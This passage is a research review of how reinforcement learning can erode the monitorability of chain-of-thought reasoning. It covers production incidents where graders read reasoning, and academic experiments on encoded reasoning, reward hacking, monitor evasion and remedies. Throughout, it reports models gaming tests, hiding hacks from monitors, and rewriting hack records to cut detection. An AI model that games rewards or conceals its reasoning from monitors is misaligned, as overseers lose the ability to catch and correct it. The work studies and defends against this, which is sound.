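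*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) offers a way to predict which rewards will cause trouble. It divides the reward into a part that depends only on the output and a part that depends only on the text of the chain of thought. The two parts conflict when the chain of thought cannot both score well and describe the computation that earns the output reward. For example, they conflict when a model gains reward by hacking but loses reward for writing about hacks.

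Many rewards on the reasoning text create no conflict. For example, a model given extra reward for reasoning in capital letters could still describe its hack in capitals. Kaufmann and colleagues call such rewards orthogonal. They call a reward aligned when earning it also requires reasoning that improves the output, such as a reward for logically sound steps.

The framework was tested on two tasks: inserting backdoors, or hidden weaknesses, into code, and tracking a sequence of coin flips to work out the final state. As the framework predicted, monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. A length penalty created a conflict in the coin task because models abbreviated their working until a monitor could no longer tell what it referred to. A penalty can therefore reduce monitorability even when it is unrelated to misbehaviour.

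Google's accident fits the description of a conflict, because the penalty was for shortcuts and a model that still benefited from taking them did better if it stopped discussing them. OpenAI's appears to have been mostly orthogonal, since access to the reasoning hardly changed the scores. Anthropic's could have been either, depending on the environment. Code that checked whether a file was in the right folder would probably have ignored the reasoning, while a preference model might have marked it down if it looked careless or dishonest.

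| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Unclear, in a small run | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Several, including GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Extent of exposure | Unclear | About 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview | 1.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| What reached the reasoning | A penalty for shortcuts | Reward code, sometimes with a preference model | Language-model graders |
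| Known effect | More hidden shortcuts | Unknown | No clear loss of monitorability |

A rough calculation shows why the share of exposed episodes is a poor measure of the pressure to hide:

average cost of openness = share of episodes exposed × reward lost for being open when exposed

If the grader sees the reasoning in 8% of episodes but ignores it, the model receives no penalty for admitting a hack. If the grader deducts half a point for an admitted hack, the average penalty is 0.04 points. But that average is misleading if all the exposed episodes are office tasks, because the penalty on those tasks is the full half point. The model could learn to hide hacks there and still discuss them elsewhere.

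If the habit spread, training on the other 92% of episodes would not necessarily undo it. When no grader sees the reasoning, training pushes the model back towards openness only if writing about the hack helps it succeed. It is therefore hard to dismiss an exposure just because it is small.

One reason for optimism is that Kaufmann and colleagues found conflicting rewards significantly harder to optimise than the others, which they attribute to models' strong default tendency to reason transparently. A brief or diluted conflict may therefore have no noticeable effect. However, Google's run produced hiding despite being small, so the required pressure is attainable when the penalty targets the behaviour itself.

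### Policies against training on monitors

All three companies want to avoid this kind of pressure. Google says in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by the commentator thezvi, that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. It urges other developers to preserve readable reasoning too. Dragan and Popa present the accident with the shortcut penalty as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

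Anthropic says that it does not train directly against the monitors it uses during training or deployment, or against its alignment audits. Its April update lists two exceptions to its practice of not training against chain-of-thought monitoring. One is the technical error, and the other is that it trained on transcripts from earlier models, some of which it had selected using filters with access to the reasoning. Such filtering could also favour transcripts with harmless-looking reasoning, although it involves no reward.

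OpenAI has advised against strong supervision of the chain of thought since 2025, and its detection system now lets it check whether its own training follows that advice. Before OpenAI's accident became public, Redwood Research praised the company for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. Even well-informed outsiders could not tell that a grader had been reading that reasoning.

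These policies still allow indirect pressure. Google uses its monitors' findings to fix weaknesses in its training environments, and Anthropic also acts on what its monitors find. To limit the risk, Anthropic separates the monitor that finds a problem from the data used to correct it. It builds a simple test that recreates the problem, trains on different data, and uses the test to check whether the correction works. Anthropic doesn't use the original monitor in this process, so that monitor can still provide independent evidence.

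Anthropic also changed the incentives in some new environments, which train the model not to exceed its permissions or take destructive steps. These environments reward the model only for avoiding such behaviour, not for completing the task. The model therefore has no incentive to look for a hidden violation, since it would earn no more than an honest refusal.

One of Anthropic's tests suggests what could happen without such precautions. The company had Mythos Preview rewrite records of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably detected, to make detection less likely. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but no hack's detection rate fell low enough for Anthropic to consider it a severe problem. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, detection rates fell that low for about 40% of the hacks. Anthropic considers the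 repeated version unrealistically hard because it does not train against this monitor, but that defence depends on the company keeping the monitor out of training.

Some incentives to evade oversight remain even when the chain of thought is not graded. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that when safety violations still increase expected reward despite an imperfect monitor's penalties, training can favour treating safety rules as obstacles. It can also favour motivated reasoning, in which the model rationalises the action that earns more reward, even when the reasoning is never graded. If Google's penalty had applied only to actions, as intended, it would still have favoured shortcuts that escaped detection.

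### Checking for the error

Simple checks could have caught the larger accidents. Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes contain exposed reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one is over 99.9%. The chance falls to 78% at OpenAI's rate of 1.5%, and to no more than about 1% at the 0.01% rate of Anthropic's smaller error. This check would also usually miss exposure at Anthropic's new target rate of 0.1%, since 100 samples would reveal it less than 10% of the time.

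An automated test can cover far more episodes. It changes the chain of thought, keeps the rest of the record the same, and checks whether the reward changes. Graders sometimes give different scores to the same input, so the test must look for differences larger than this variation. Redwood estimates that noticing the 8% error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable checking process would have taken a couple of weeks. Catching the error then could have kept it from reaching Mythos Preview.

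### What the accidents can establish

The accidents show that graders can receive the chain of thought even at companies that intend to keep it ungraded, and that the error can persist through several models. A designed experiment could not have shown this. The accidents also show how this pressure occurs in practice. A grader intended for another purpose receives the reasoning in a few areas, while most training continues normally.

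The main weakness of these accidents as evidence is that they lack controls. A model could hide more of its reasoning during a run because it has become better at a hack and no longer needs to think about it in writing, whether or not the grader sees the reasoning. The best control is to repeat the training without the error, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Instant, but this is expensive for a large model. Comparing a model with its successor is less reliable, because companies sometimes train new models on the outputs of old ones. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra scores lower than earlier models on its standard monitorability tests. Graded reasoning in an earlier model could have contributed to the lower scores, as could greater capability, and the scores alone are not enough to separate these causes.

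Outsiders also depend on what each company chooses to publish. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 disclosures, thezvi credits Anthropic with revealing much that it did not have to. A company that looks harder for errors and reports more of them may appear more careless than one that does not look. Comparing the accidents would require figures such as the number of affected episodes and the average change in reward, which are often commercially sensitive.

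How convincing the evidence is therefore depends partly on trust in OpenAI. Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's case, found it very reasonable assuming the withheld details would support its conclusion, but "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure readers.

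## Small models trained with a penalty on their reasoning

Accidents in production training rarely have a control run, but academics who work with models of a few billion parameters can repeat their training runs. They can train the same model with and without a penalty, change what the penalty targets, and count the cheating without relying on the monitor. However, they usually have to make the cheating easy for the model to find if they want to see any hiding on a small budget.

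### Banning particular words

The simplest monitor is a list of forbidden strings. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) penalised such strings in reasoning that the model needed to reach its answer. OpenAI's agent could probably cheat without writing about it, so it could stop mentioning it. But a model that needs its written reasoning has to find another way to write it, do the computation in its activations, or accept a lower score.

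In one task, the model tracked a coin through a series of flips and reported which side was up, so guessing would score 50%. Training penalized the model whenever its reasoning contained the usual words or initials for the two sides. According to *Can LLMs learn steganographic reasoning via RL*, an earlier write-up by part of the same team, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (about 3 billion parameters) still recorded the coin's position after each flip, but used short substitutes that the penalty did not cover.

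The researchers then checked whether the model needed these substitutes. They started its answer with a record that contained mistakes and let the model finish. The model appeared to treat the record as correct and continue from it, and its accuracy dropped significantly. If it had tracked the coin in its activations, it could have ignored the false record. This is much better evidence that the computation happened in the text than OpenAI's experiment provided.

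In other tasks, the model avoided penalised words in simpler ways. When the team penalised the usual terms for multiplication, the model repeatedly switched to synonyms. In a logic puzzle with invented nouns, it misspelled the forbidden noun. Both changes avoided the words on the penalty list, but a person or a language model could still have followed the text easily.

The penalty also changed how models wrote strings it did not cover. In a task where the forbidden strings were names, the model learned to replace names in general, including names the researchers had kept out of training. A developer who bans a few examples of a topic may therefore teach a model to avoid plain words for the whole topic.

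The coin result was hard to obtain. According to *Can LLMs learn steganographic reasoning via RL*, most attempts failed because the model never tried a workable substitute or found an easy way around the monitor. The team added partial rewards, a graded sequence of tasks, and settings that kept the model's attempts varied, but did not test which of these were necessary. In the later paper, only one of three coin-flip runs converged on a solution, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

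The tasks involved no misbehaviour. The penalty fell on harmless words that the model needed, and the problems were short. The monitor could only match strings, whereas a frontier developer would probably use a language model that could recognise synonyms. The experiment gives evidence about what happens to necessary working when its usual wording is penalised, but it doesn't test whether a model would hide a plan to cheat in the same way.

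### The dispute over "steganographic"

Skaf and colleagues call the result steganographic because the model encodes its reasoning in strings that the monitor does not recognise. Schulz and colleagues reject that label and call the result encoded reasoning, because the model did not try to disguise its reasoning as text about something else.

*Can LLMs learn steganographic reasoning via RL* is not entirely consistent, because it defines encoded reasoning as illegible but also describes the reasoning in this experiment as legible. Part of the difficulty is that the tasks differ. A multiplication written with synonyms is readable, so it isn't encoded reasoning by that definition. The coin record looks odd, and a reader may need a moment to work out what the marks mean, so it is closer to a simple code. A commenter on the paper suggested that the same model, used as a monitor, might have recognised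 the substitutes that the string-matching rule missed.

Schulz and colleagues have the stronger argument about whether to call this reasoning steganographic. Steganographic reasoning requires an innocent cover, and a record of coin flips in unusual notation is still visibly a record of coin flips. The distinction affects how worried a developer should be. In the experiment, the reasoning stayed visible, in a form that a better monitor might be able to read. If a word ban had instead taught a 3-billion-parameter model to compute inside an innocent essay, the absence of suspicious reasoning would be weak evidence that a model was not doing a dangerous task.

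Reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer has to appear somewhere in the text, but a penalty can change the wording without making the reasoning less useful to the model. If a developer kept adding each new substitute to the forbidden list, training might push the text further from ordinary English.

### A language model as the monitor

Several groups have used a language model as the monitor, which is closer to OpenAI's experiment. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks, each with a flaw in the grading:

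- In short Python exercises, the reward depended on two tests that the model could see. A third, hidden test checked whether the program worked more generally.
- In difficult mathematics problems, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- In a task that required translating mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the grader checked only whether the result compiled. A trivial statement with no connection to the original could earn full reward.

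The monitor was also a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It read the problem and the reasoning but not the answer, and the reward was higher when it judged that the model being trained was not hacking.

On the Python task, the model hacked less during roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then learned to fool the monitor and returned to hacking. OpenAI had seen the same pattern in its agent, so the pattern does not depend on a frontier model or on OpenAI's private environments. Anwar and colleagues averaged their curves over three runs and found similar results on the Python task with three more models.

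On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor became much less accurate even in training without a penalty, where its verdict had no effect on the reward. The penalty reduced its accuracy further. A researcher who had trained only a penalised model would have blamed the penalty for the whole loss on these two tasks.

A second language model rated the final reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning how fully it set out the steps to the answer. Legibility stayed above 3.9 in every condition, which suggests that the models were not writing in a secret code. Coverage was higher with the penalty than without it, at 1.67 versus 0.81 on the Python task and 3.27 versus 2.13 on the mathematics task. The penalised models appeared to explain themselves more fully while their monitor became less accurate. The researchers' examples contain reasoning that reads like a real attempt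 at the problem, followed by an answer that exploits the flaw. A developer who relied on general ratings of reasoning quality could miss this kind of hiding, or even mistake it for an improvement.

In a follow-up study, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on the Python task under monitor pressure and selected a version that often hacked and concealed it. This version hacked in 86.3% of attempts. The monitor flagged 1.4% of those hacks and 2.9% of the clean attempts, so it was slightly more likely to flag a clean attempt than a hack. The product of its true positive and true negative rates was about 0.014, compared with 0.25 for a coin toss. Because the researchers chose this version for its concealment, these figures describe one of the worst cases rather than a typical one.

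The hack label on this task is imperfect because a program that passes the two visible tests and fails the hidden one may contain an honest mistake rather than a deliberate shortcut. No monitor could find an intention to cheat in the reasoning behind an honest mistake, so some of the apparent misses may not be the result of hiding.

The researchers also helped the models find the hacks. Before reinforcement learning on the Python task, they trained the model on a small set of examples that exploited the tests, and on the mathematics task they put hints about the flaw in the instructions. Without this help, a model would need many attempts to discover the hack. In OpenAI's ordinary production training, the agent discovered its hacks on its own. The academic tasks are also much shorter than work on a full code repository, and a model hardly needs a written plan to answer with a negative number.

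### Hiding on tasks outside the training set

A penalty in frontier training is likely to cover only some of the tasks on which a model could cheat. *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks* (Mitrani, Bhanji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that learns to hide its reasoning on some tasks also hides it on others. Other papers cite this work as Hadida and colleagues.

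They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions accompanied by leaked information. The instructions told the models to ignore the leak, but the reward favoured the answer it pointed to. There were four versions of the task:

| Task | What the prompt leaked | What earned the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | A grader's scores, which were wrong | The answer the grader had scored highly |
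| Factual questions | The user's own belief | Agreement with the user |
| Choice between programs | A narrow set of tests | A faulty program that passed them |
| Moral choices | A benefit to the user | The corrupt option |

Mitrani and colleagues trained each model on three of these tasks and kept the fourth for testing. They rotated which task was left out and repeated the training with four random seeds, the starting values that make otherwise identical runs differ. Each run included 800 ordinary exam questions to limit unrelated changes in the model. They also tested every model on a fifth task, never used in training, in which a user states a dangerous medical belief and the model can agree or correct it.

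The penalty had two versions. In one, a language model read the chain of thought and lowered the reward if it revealed the cheating. In the other, the language model read only the summary that the model being trained wrote for the user after reasoning.

With the penalty on their reasoning, the models cheated on the training tasks almost as often as they could, while the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. In the runs that the researchers plotted, cheating on the omitted task and the medical questions also increased during training while the monitor's detection rate stayed near zero, although the penalty had never applied to those tasks.

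The penalty on the summary produced the same pattern, even though no monitor graded the model's reasoning during training. In one medical example, the model pretended to be unsure about basic first aid for burns and then chose the user's preferred remedy, essential oils, over the correct treatment. If this result holds up, a company that never penalises the chain of thought could still lose readable reasoning by penalising what users see.

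The reward in both arms included a term for the length of the chain of thought, although Mitrani and colleagues describe the second arm as free of optimisation pressure on the reasoning. That term did not depend on whether the reasoning mentioned the leak, so it is unlikely to explain the hiding. It might have encouraged padding, though, and the researchers did find some reasoning made up of loosely related sentences with little content. In other cases, the model wrote as if it were confused and guessing, or produced a normal-looking analysis that never mentioned why it favoured the answer.

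The evidence for transfer is weaker than the plotted curves suggest, because each curve is the clearest example from four runs. If any one run had a 30% chance of showing clear transfer, at least one of four would show it 76% of the time, and a reader who saw only that run would greatly overestimate how reliable the effect is. The curves establish that hiding can transfer, but a developer would also want to know the average over all four runs.

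The models might also have learned a rule about the format, since the leaked information always appeared between the same markers. To test this, Mitrani and colleagues rewrote the questions to put the leak in ordinary prose. For Qwen3-8B trained with a penalty on its reasoning, the hiding still transferred, though less strongly, when the omitted task was the choice between programs or the exam questions with leaked scores. It did not transfer to the questions about the user's belief, and results on the moral choices diverged. So in at least some cases the models had learned something about the content of the cheating, but part of the apparent generality depended on familiar formatting.

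Another limit is that both arms had a penalty, so neither can serve as a control. As a model practises choosing leaked answers, it may need to discuss them less, even without a penalty. This is a serious possibility, because Anwar and colleagues saw monitor accuracy fall without monitor pressure on two of their three tasks. The two arms do show that hiding can follow from either placement of the penalty. A third arm, with the same reward for cheating and no penalty, would help to show how much of the hiding the penalties caused.

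These tasks are also very different from frontier training. The prompt includes the cheat and effectively labels it with an instruction not to use it. Choosing one of a few options takes a single step, and the model can use the leak without writing anything down. Mitrani and colleagues acknowledge that hiding might transfer less readily if the cheating required written reasoning.

### Which penalties cause conflict

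Kaufmann and colleagues predict trouble when a reward on the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output. Their framework helps to explain why some of these penalties did more damage than others, and it mostly fits the results of the other experiments. It is useful mainly because a developer can look for such a conflict before training.

| Reward on the reasoning | Can the model earn it and still show its working? | Result |
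|---|---|---|
| Avoid the usual words for multiplication | Yes, by using synonyms | The word list failed, but the text stayed readable |
| Avoid a monitor's flag while hacking Python tests | No, if the reasoning describes the hack | In the selected version, the monitor caught 1.4% of hacks |
| Make a monitor expect the wrong answer to an equation | No, because correct working reveals the answer | The monitor rejected almost all the reasoning |
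| Use fewer words | Up to a point | Ratings of the reasoning fell by 2% to 8% |

The multiplication example shows that the word "monitorability" is ambiguous. When a model replaces a listed word with a synonym, a language model can still follow the working, but a monitor that searches for listed strings misses it. The same reward can therefore make one kind of monitor useless without affecting another, so a developer who classifies a reward in advance has to specify which monitor will be used.

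Anwar and colleagues designed the equation task so that the two rewards directly conflict. The model had to solve simple equations with one unknown, while its reasoning had to convince the monitor that the answer would be wrong. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to leave steps out of its reasoning and do them in its activations. The monitor then rejected almost all of its reasoning, but the model could not always do the missing steps correctly, and its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to almost 60%. Its average response shrank from about 150 tokens to about 100.

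Unlike the smaller model, the 7-billion-parameter version could fool the monitor almost completely and still score well, presumably because it could do more of the arithmetic without writing it down. When the researchers warned the monitor to expect missing steps, the larger model took much longer to learn to fool it but eventually succeeded in 90% of cases. A little over twice as many parameters was enough to let the larger model omit steps that the smaller one needed to write down. An experiment on a small model could therefore overestimate how much accuracy a frontier model would lose by hiding the same steps.

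The conflict can also be partial, as with pressure to write less. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, to reason more briefly while still answering correctly. After 200 steps, a combined rating of its reasoning's legibility and coverage had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on graduate-level science questions, and from 3.96 to 3.87 on a broader set of exam questions. These losses are much smaller than the collapse on the Python task. The model could cut repetition first and only later had to cut steps that a reader needed. The length penalty in Kaufmann and colleagues' coin task did more damage.

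The framework does not cover every case in which monitoring becomes less reliable. In the second arm of the study by Mitrani and colleagues, the penalty applied to the summary, and there was no reward for keeping the cheating out of the reasoning. The unpenalised mathematics and Lean runs had no reward on the reasoning at all. Monitoring still became less reliable in these cases, which the framework does not predict because the output reward had nothing to conflict with. A developer can use the framework to reject a dangerous reward on the reasoning, but passing this check does not guarantee that the reasoning will remain useful to a monitor.

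It is also easier to apply to a designed task than to production training, because an academic can write the two parts of the reward separately and decide in advance whether they conflict. A frontier developer may use a preference model that gives a whole transcript one score, which is harder to separate into parts.

### Reversing the hiding

Small models also make it practical to test remedies. The one proposed by Anwar and colleagues rewards reasoning that is informative about the particular output that follows it. For each problem, the model produces a group of attempts. The researchers take the output of one attempt and compare how probable it is after its own reasoning with how probable it is, on average, after all the reasoning in the group:

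information reward = log(probability after its own reasoning) − log(average probability after all the reasoning)

Suppose a group has four attempts, and the model gives the program from one attempt a probability of 0.8 after that attempt's reasoning and 0.2 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83 with natural logarithms. If the reasoning has no bearing on the choice of program, the probability is the same in every case and the reward is zero. The experiments used groups of 16 and divided the result by the length of the output.

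The reward is motivated by a result about mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can improve an ideal monitor's accuracy, compared with reading only the prompt, by at most the square root of twice the mutual information between the reasoning and the behaviour being monitored. If the reasoning carries 0.02 units of information about whether the model will hack, even a perfect monitor can gain no more than 20 percentage points. The training reward measures information about the whole output, which is necessary for such a gain but not sufficient, because a chain of thought might predict a program's variable names very well and reveal nothing about whether the program cheats.

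When the researchers added this reward to the monitor penalty, the model stopped hacking on the Python task, never started on the mathematics task, and hacked less on the Lean task.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* tests whether similar training can repair a model that already hides its hacks. The researchers started from the selected Python model and removed the task reward and the monitor. One version used an information reward focused on the least informative reasoning. Another also limited how much the model could change the program it wrote after a given chain of thought, to discourage it from inventing a private language. The last column is calculated from the reported averages.

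| | Hacks | Correct programs | Hacks flagged | Clean attempts flagged | Product score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| Information reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |
| With the added limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |

The version without the limit has the higher product score, but about two-thirds of its attempts were neither hacks nor correct programs. The version with the limit wrote far more working code and caused fewer false alarms, but its monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks.

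After the repair, undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, mainly because the model hacked less often. To find out why, the researchers swapped chains of thought between the original and repaired models. The original model could already write correct code when given suitable reasoning, and the repair mostly taught it to produce such reasoning. This suggests that the chain of thought influenced which program the model wrote, even though it did not disclose the hack. The repair is therefore less relevant to a model that can't solve the task honestly, since that model would have no correct behaviour to return to.

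The remedy worked less well when the rewards directly conflicted. On the equation task, the 7-billion-parameter model became more accurate with the information reward, but the ordinary monitor still wrongly rejected 80% of its reasoning. The method also measures what the model itself can extract from its reasoning, so a code that only the model understands could earn a high reward. Anwar and colleagues suggest using another model to measure the information instead. This would penalise such codes, but the measure would be harder to estimate and optimise.

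## Small models whose reasoning was never penalised

A drop in monitorability during a penalised run does not prove that the penalty caused it. Suppose a monitor's product score falls from 0.80 to 0.20 in a penalised run. If the score falls to 0.30 in a matching run without the penalty, the penalty lowered it by only 0.10. If it instead rises to 0.90, the penalty lowered it by 0.70. Researchers have seen monitorability rise in some unpenalised runs and fall in others, so a study of monitor pressure needs a control run on its own tasks.

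### Ordinary training can raise monitorability

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics, code, science, instruction following, and mixtures of these, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. In most tests, they added hints to the questions and used a 32-billion-parameter model as the monitor. The table shows changes in the product score, averaged over both models and several groups of test questions.

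| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably somewhat inflated, because choosing the best point in a fluctuating series would show a gain even if nothing had changed. The averages also hide some losses. For example, training the larger model on science made it significantly harder to monitor on code questions and on tests of deliberate underperformance.

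Xiong and colleagues attribute the better scores mainly to more uniform responses and greater attention to the prompt, so the scores do not show that the models relied more on their reasoning. A model that attends more to the prompt may mention a hint more often, which would raise its score even if it relied no more on its reasoning. These runs also rewarded what the instructions asked for, so the models had no planted hack to learn, which makes the runs a good control for clean training but not for training with a loophole.

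### How a reward on the output can change the reasoning

Output supervision can still affect what a model writes in its chain of thought. Drori and colleagues (2025) propose two mechanisms for this in *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought*. One is that the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model trained to keep admissions of cheating out of its answers may learn to keep them out of its reasoning too.

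The other mechanism is that each answer depends on the text before it. Suppose a model admits a hack in 40% of its answers when its reasoning mentions the hack, but in only 10% when its reasoning omits it. If an attempt loses one point for an admission in the answer, attempts with open reasoning lose 0.40 points on average, and those that omit the hack from the reasoning lose 0.10. The training algorithm reinforces whole attempts, so it favours reasoning that omits the hack, even though no grader reads the reasoning.

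The two mechanisms call for different remedies. Using separate models for reasoning and answering would stop habits from spreading through shared parameters, but the reasoning model would still get more reward for staying silent. Applying the penalty only to the answer's tokens would remove that incentive, but the habit could still spread to the reasoning if the same parameters produce both. Either mechanism could explain why Mitrani and colleagues saw hidden reasoning after penalising only the summary, and neither requires a grader to receive the reasoning by accident, as happened in production training.

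Both mechanisms require a reward that discourages signs of misbehaviour in the output. But on the mathematics and Lean tasks that Anwar and colleagues used, monitoring became less accurate under the task reward alone, which did not discourage those signs. A reward that favours a hack can therefore be enough to make monitoring less accurate.

### Rewards that contradict the instructions

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Tianyi Lorena Yan and John Hewitt of Columbia University trained two versions of each starting model, one with a reward that matched the instructions and one with a faulty reward. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning, although attempts that ran out of tokens lost a point.

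| Task | Instruction | Matching reward | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Stay within a word limit | For staying within it | For exceeding it |
| Judging | Judge two responses fairly | For equal scores, because people had liked both equally | For giving 0.9 to the response from Gemini and 0.1 to the one from Claude |
| Coding | Pass all the tests | For passing all ten | For passing at least one and failing at least one |

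Yan and Hewitt used GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA, and trained each version with three random seeds. The main monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the instructions and the reasoning but not the output. The researchers could count hacks without the monitor by counting words, reading the scores or running the tests.

They report an intervention score, which differs slightly from the usual product:

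intervention score = adjusted true positive rate × √(true negative rate with the faulty reward × true negative rate in the control)

This is the same lenient adjustment that Guan and colleagues use for hints, with the faulty reward in place of the hint. For GPT-OSS-20B on the coding task, a monitor gets the full score for true positive rate if it flags at least 78% of the hacks.

The next table gives the range of averages across the three models.

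| Task | Hack rate, matching reward | Hack rate, faulty reward | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0% | 100% | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Judging | 0% | 93% to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Coding | 11% to 15% | 59% to 67% | 0.00 to 0.27 |

The hack rate averaged 87% with the faulty reward and 5% with the matching one. The monitor's main failure was missing hacks, as it flagged only about 18% of them. The intervention score averaged 0.13, which is lower than the 0.25 that a coin toss would typically score, but a coin toss would also flag half the clean attempts.

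The reasoning usually still addressed the stated task while the output broke its rules. On the length task, the reasoning included plans to stay within the limit, but the output was up to three times as long. On the judging task, the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response, although that determined the reward.

Coding results varied greatly between seeds. In some runs, the GPT-OSS models drafted the program in their reasoning, so the monitor could check the draft for errors. In others, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which gave the monitor nothing to check. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average score and the standard deviation across seeds were both 0.27. Researchers who ran only one seed per condition could easily mistake this variation for the effect of a penalty.

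A better monitor helped only where the reasoning contained relevant evidence. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna raised the intervention score by an average of 0.09 but did not improve it on the judging task. On the length task, Luna was better at noticing that a long list of planned topics would probably produce a long answer.

The study's models rarely hacked at the start, and monitorability was low throughout as the hack rate rose, so the results don't show models losing a habit of disclosing hacks, despite the study's title. OpenAI's unpenalised agent did often write down its plan to cheat. That agent had to find a way around tests in a code repository, whereas a model can exceed a word limit by continuing to write. Whether an unpenalised model discloses a hack may therefore depend on the kind of hack.

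The faulty rewards were also unusually harsh. A correct program earned nothing on the coding task, whereas with most real loopholes correct work still earns a reward. To check whether the direct contradiction caused the low scores, Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the instructions and repeated the training. The average intervention score hardly changed, falling from 0.21 to 0.19. GPT-OSS-120B became easier to monitor because it listed more topics, while the other two models became harder to monitor.

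### Concealment or an unplanned habit

To conceal a hack, a model must represent it internally and leave it out of the text. A model can also acquire a habit, such as writing longer answers, without representing a plan to break the rules, in which case no monitor could find such a plan in its reasoning.

Yan and Hewitt ran an experiment that helps separate these possibilities. They gave the original, untrained model the reasoning of a model trained on the faulty reward, and let it write the output. On the length task, its outputs exceeded the limit 85% to 93% of the time. The reasoning therefore led to long answers, probably by listing many topics, even though it did not state an intention to break the limit.

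On the coding task, the original model hacked in 26% to 36% of attempts when given the trained models' reasoning, compared with 59% to 67% for the trained models themselves. The reasoning alone did not reproduce much of the behaviour, partly because the original model sometimes replaced it with its own. On the judging task, the trained models' reasoning often ended with the biased score, which the original model copied. A monitor could detect the preference, but not that it depended on the name Gemini.

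These results fit an unplanned habit better than deliberate concealment, especially since the reward gave the models no reason to hide anything. They don't rule out concealment, because a model could represent the rewarded rule in its activations without writing it down. Testing for that would require examining the activations.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, give another example of a hack that may need no plan. They trained small Qwen models on mathematics problems with a grader that accepted any negative number. The models left their reasoning intact and added a minus sign to the final answer. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and asked for an immediate answer, the models gave negative numbers even when the cut came early. The models seem to have learned to write a minus sign regardless of their reasoning.

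Another of Wang and colleagues' tasks looks more like concealment. The prompt disguised the correct answer as a problem number, and in one example the model could give that answer early in its reasoning. In the full text, it reached a different result, then switched to the leaked answer at the end. They call this motivated reasoning. The model had access to the answer long before it wrote any reason for it, but that doesn't establish that it meant to deceive anyone.

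They turned this early access into a detector called TRACE. It cuts the reasoning at several points, makes the model answer, and measures how much reward the answers earn. If the model earns more at early points than it did before training, TRACE flags a likely hack. The researchers scored it with F1, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. On the mathematics problems with leaked answers, TRACE scored nearly 1.0, and a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1.

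TRACE can be used without knowing whether an omission was deliberate. But it relies on the hack taking less reasoning than honest work, so a capable model that solves a problem quickly could be mistaken for one that cheats. It also has nothing to measure if a model stops writing reasoning, as one of the models did on a coding task.

A frontier model has shown a similar split between reasoning and output. Anwar and colleagues report that, during Anthropic's training of Claude Opus 4.6, the model repeatedly calculated 24, noted that it kept writing 48, and answered 48. The training data had labelled 48 as correct, and Anthropic often saw this behaviour when labels were wrong. The model openly described the conflict, so this was a learned response overriding its reasoning rather than an attempt to hide a plan.

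### Learning concealment from documents

The best evidence of concealment without a penalty on reasoning comes from a model trained on documents about monitoring. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026) first trained models on invented documents that taught them to hide known product defects from customers. They then trained one copy of each model on more documents about this behaviour, and another on documents about a monitor that looked for signs of it in the chain of thought and could have the model shut down. Both copies received the same number of documents, and neither was given examples of reasoning to imitate.

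In all eight models tested, learning about the monitor increased undetected deception. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rate rose from 3.1% to 50.9% of responses to questions about real defects. A second model judged that 93.8% of the control version's chains of thought could not have come from a case without a defect, compared with only 38.4% for the version that had read about the monitor.

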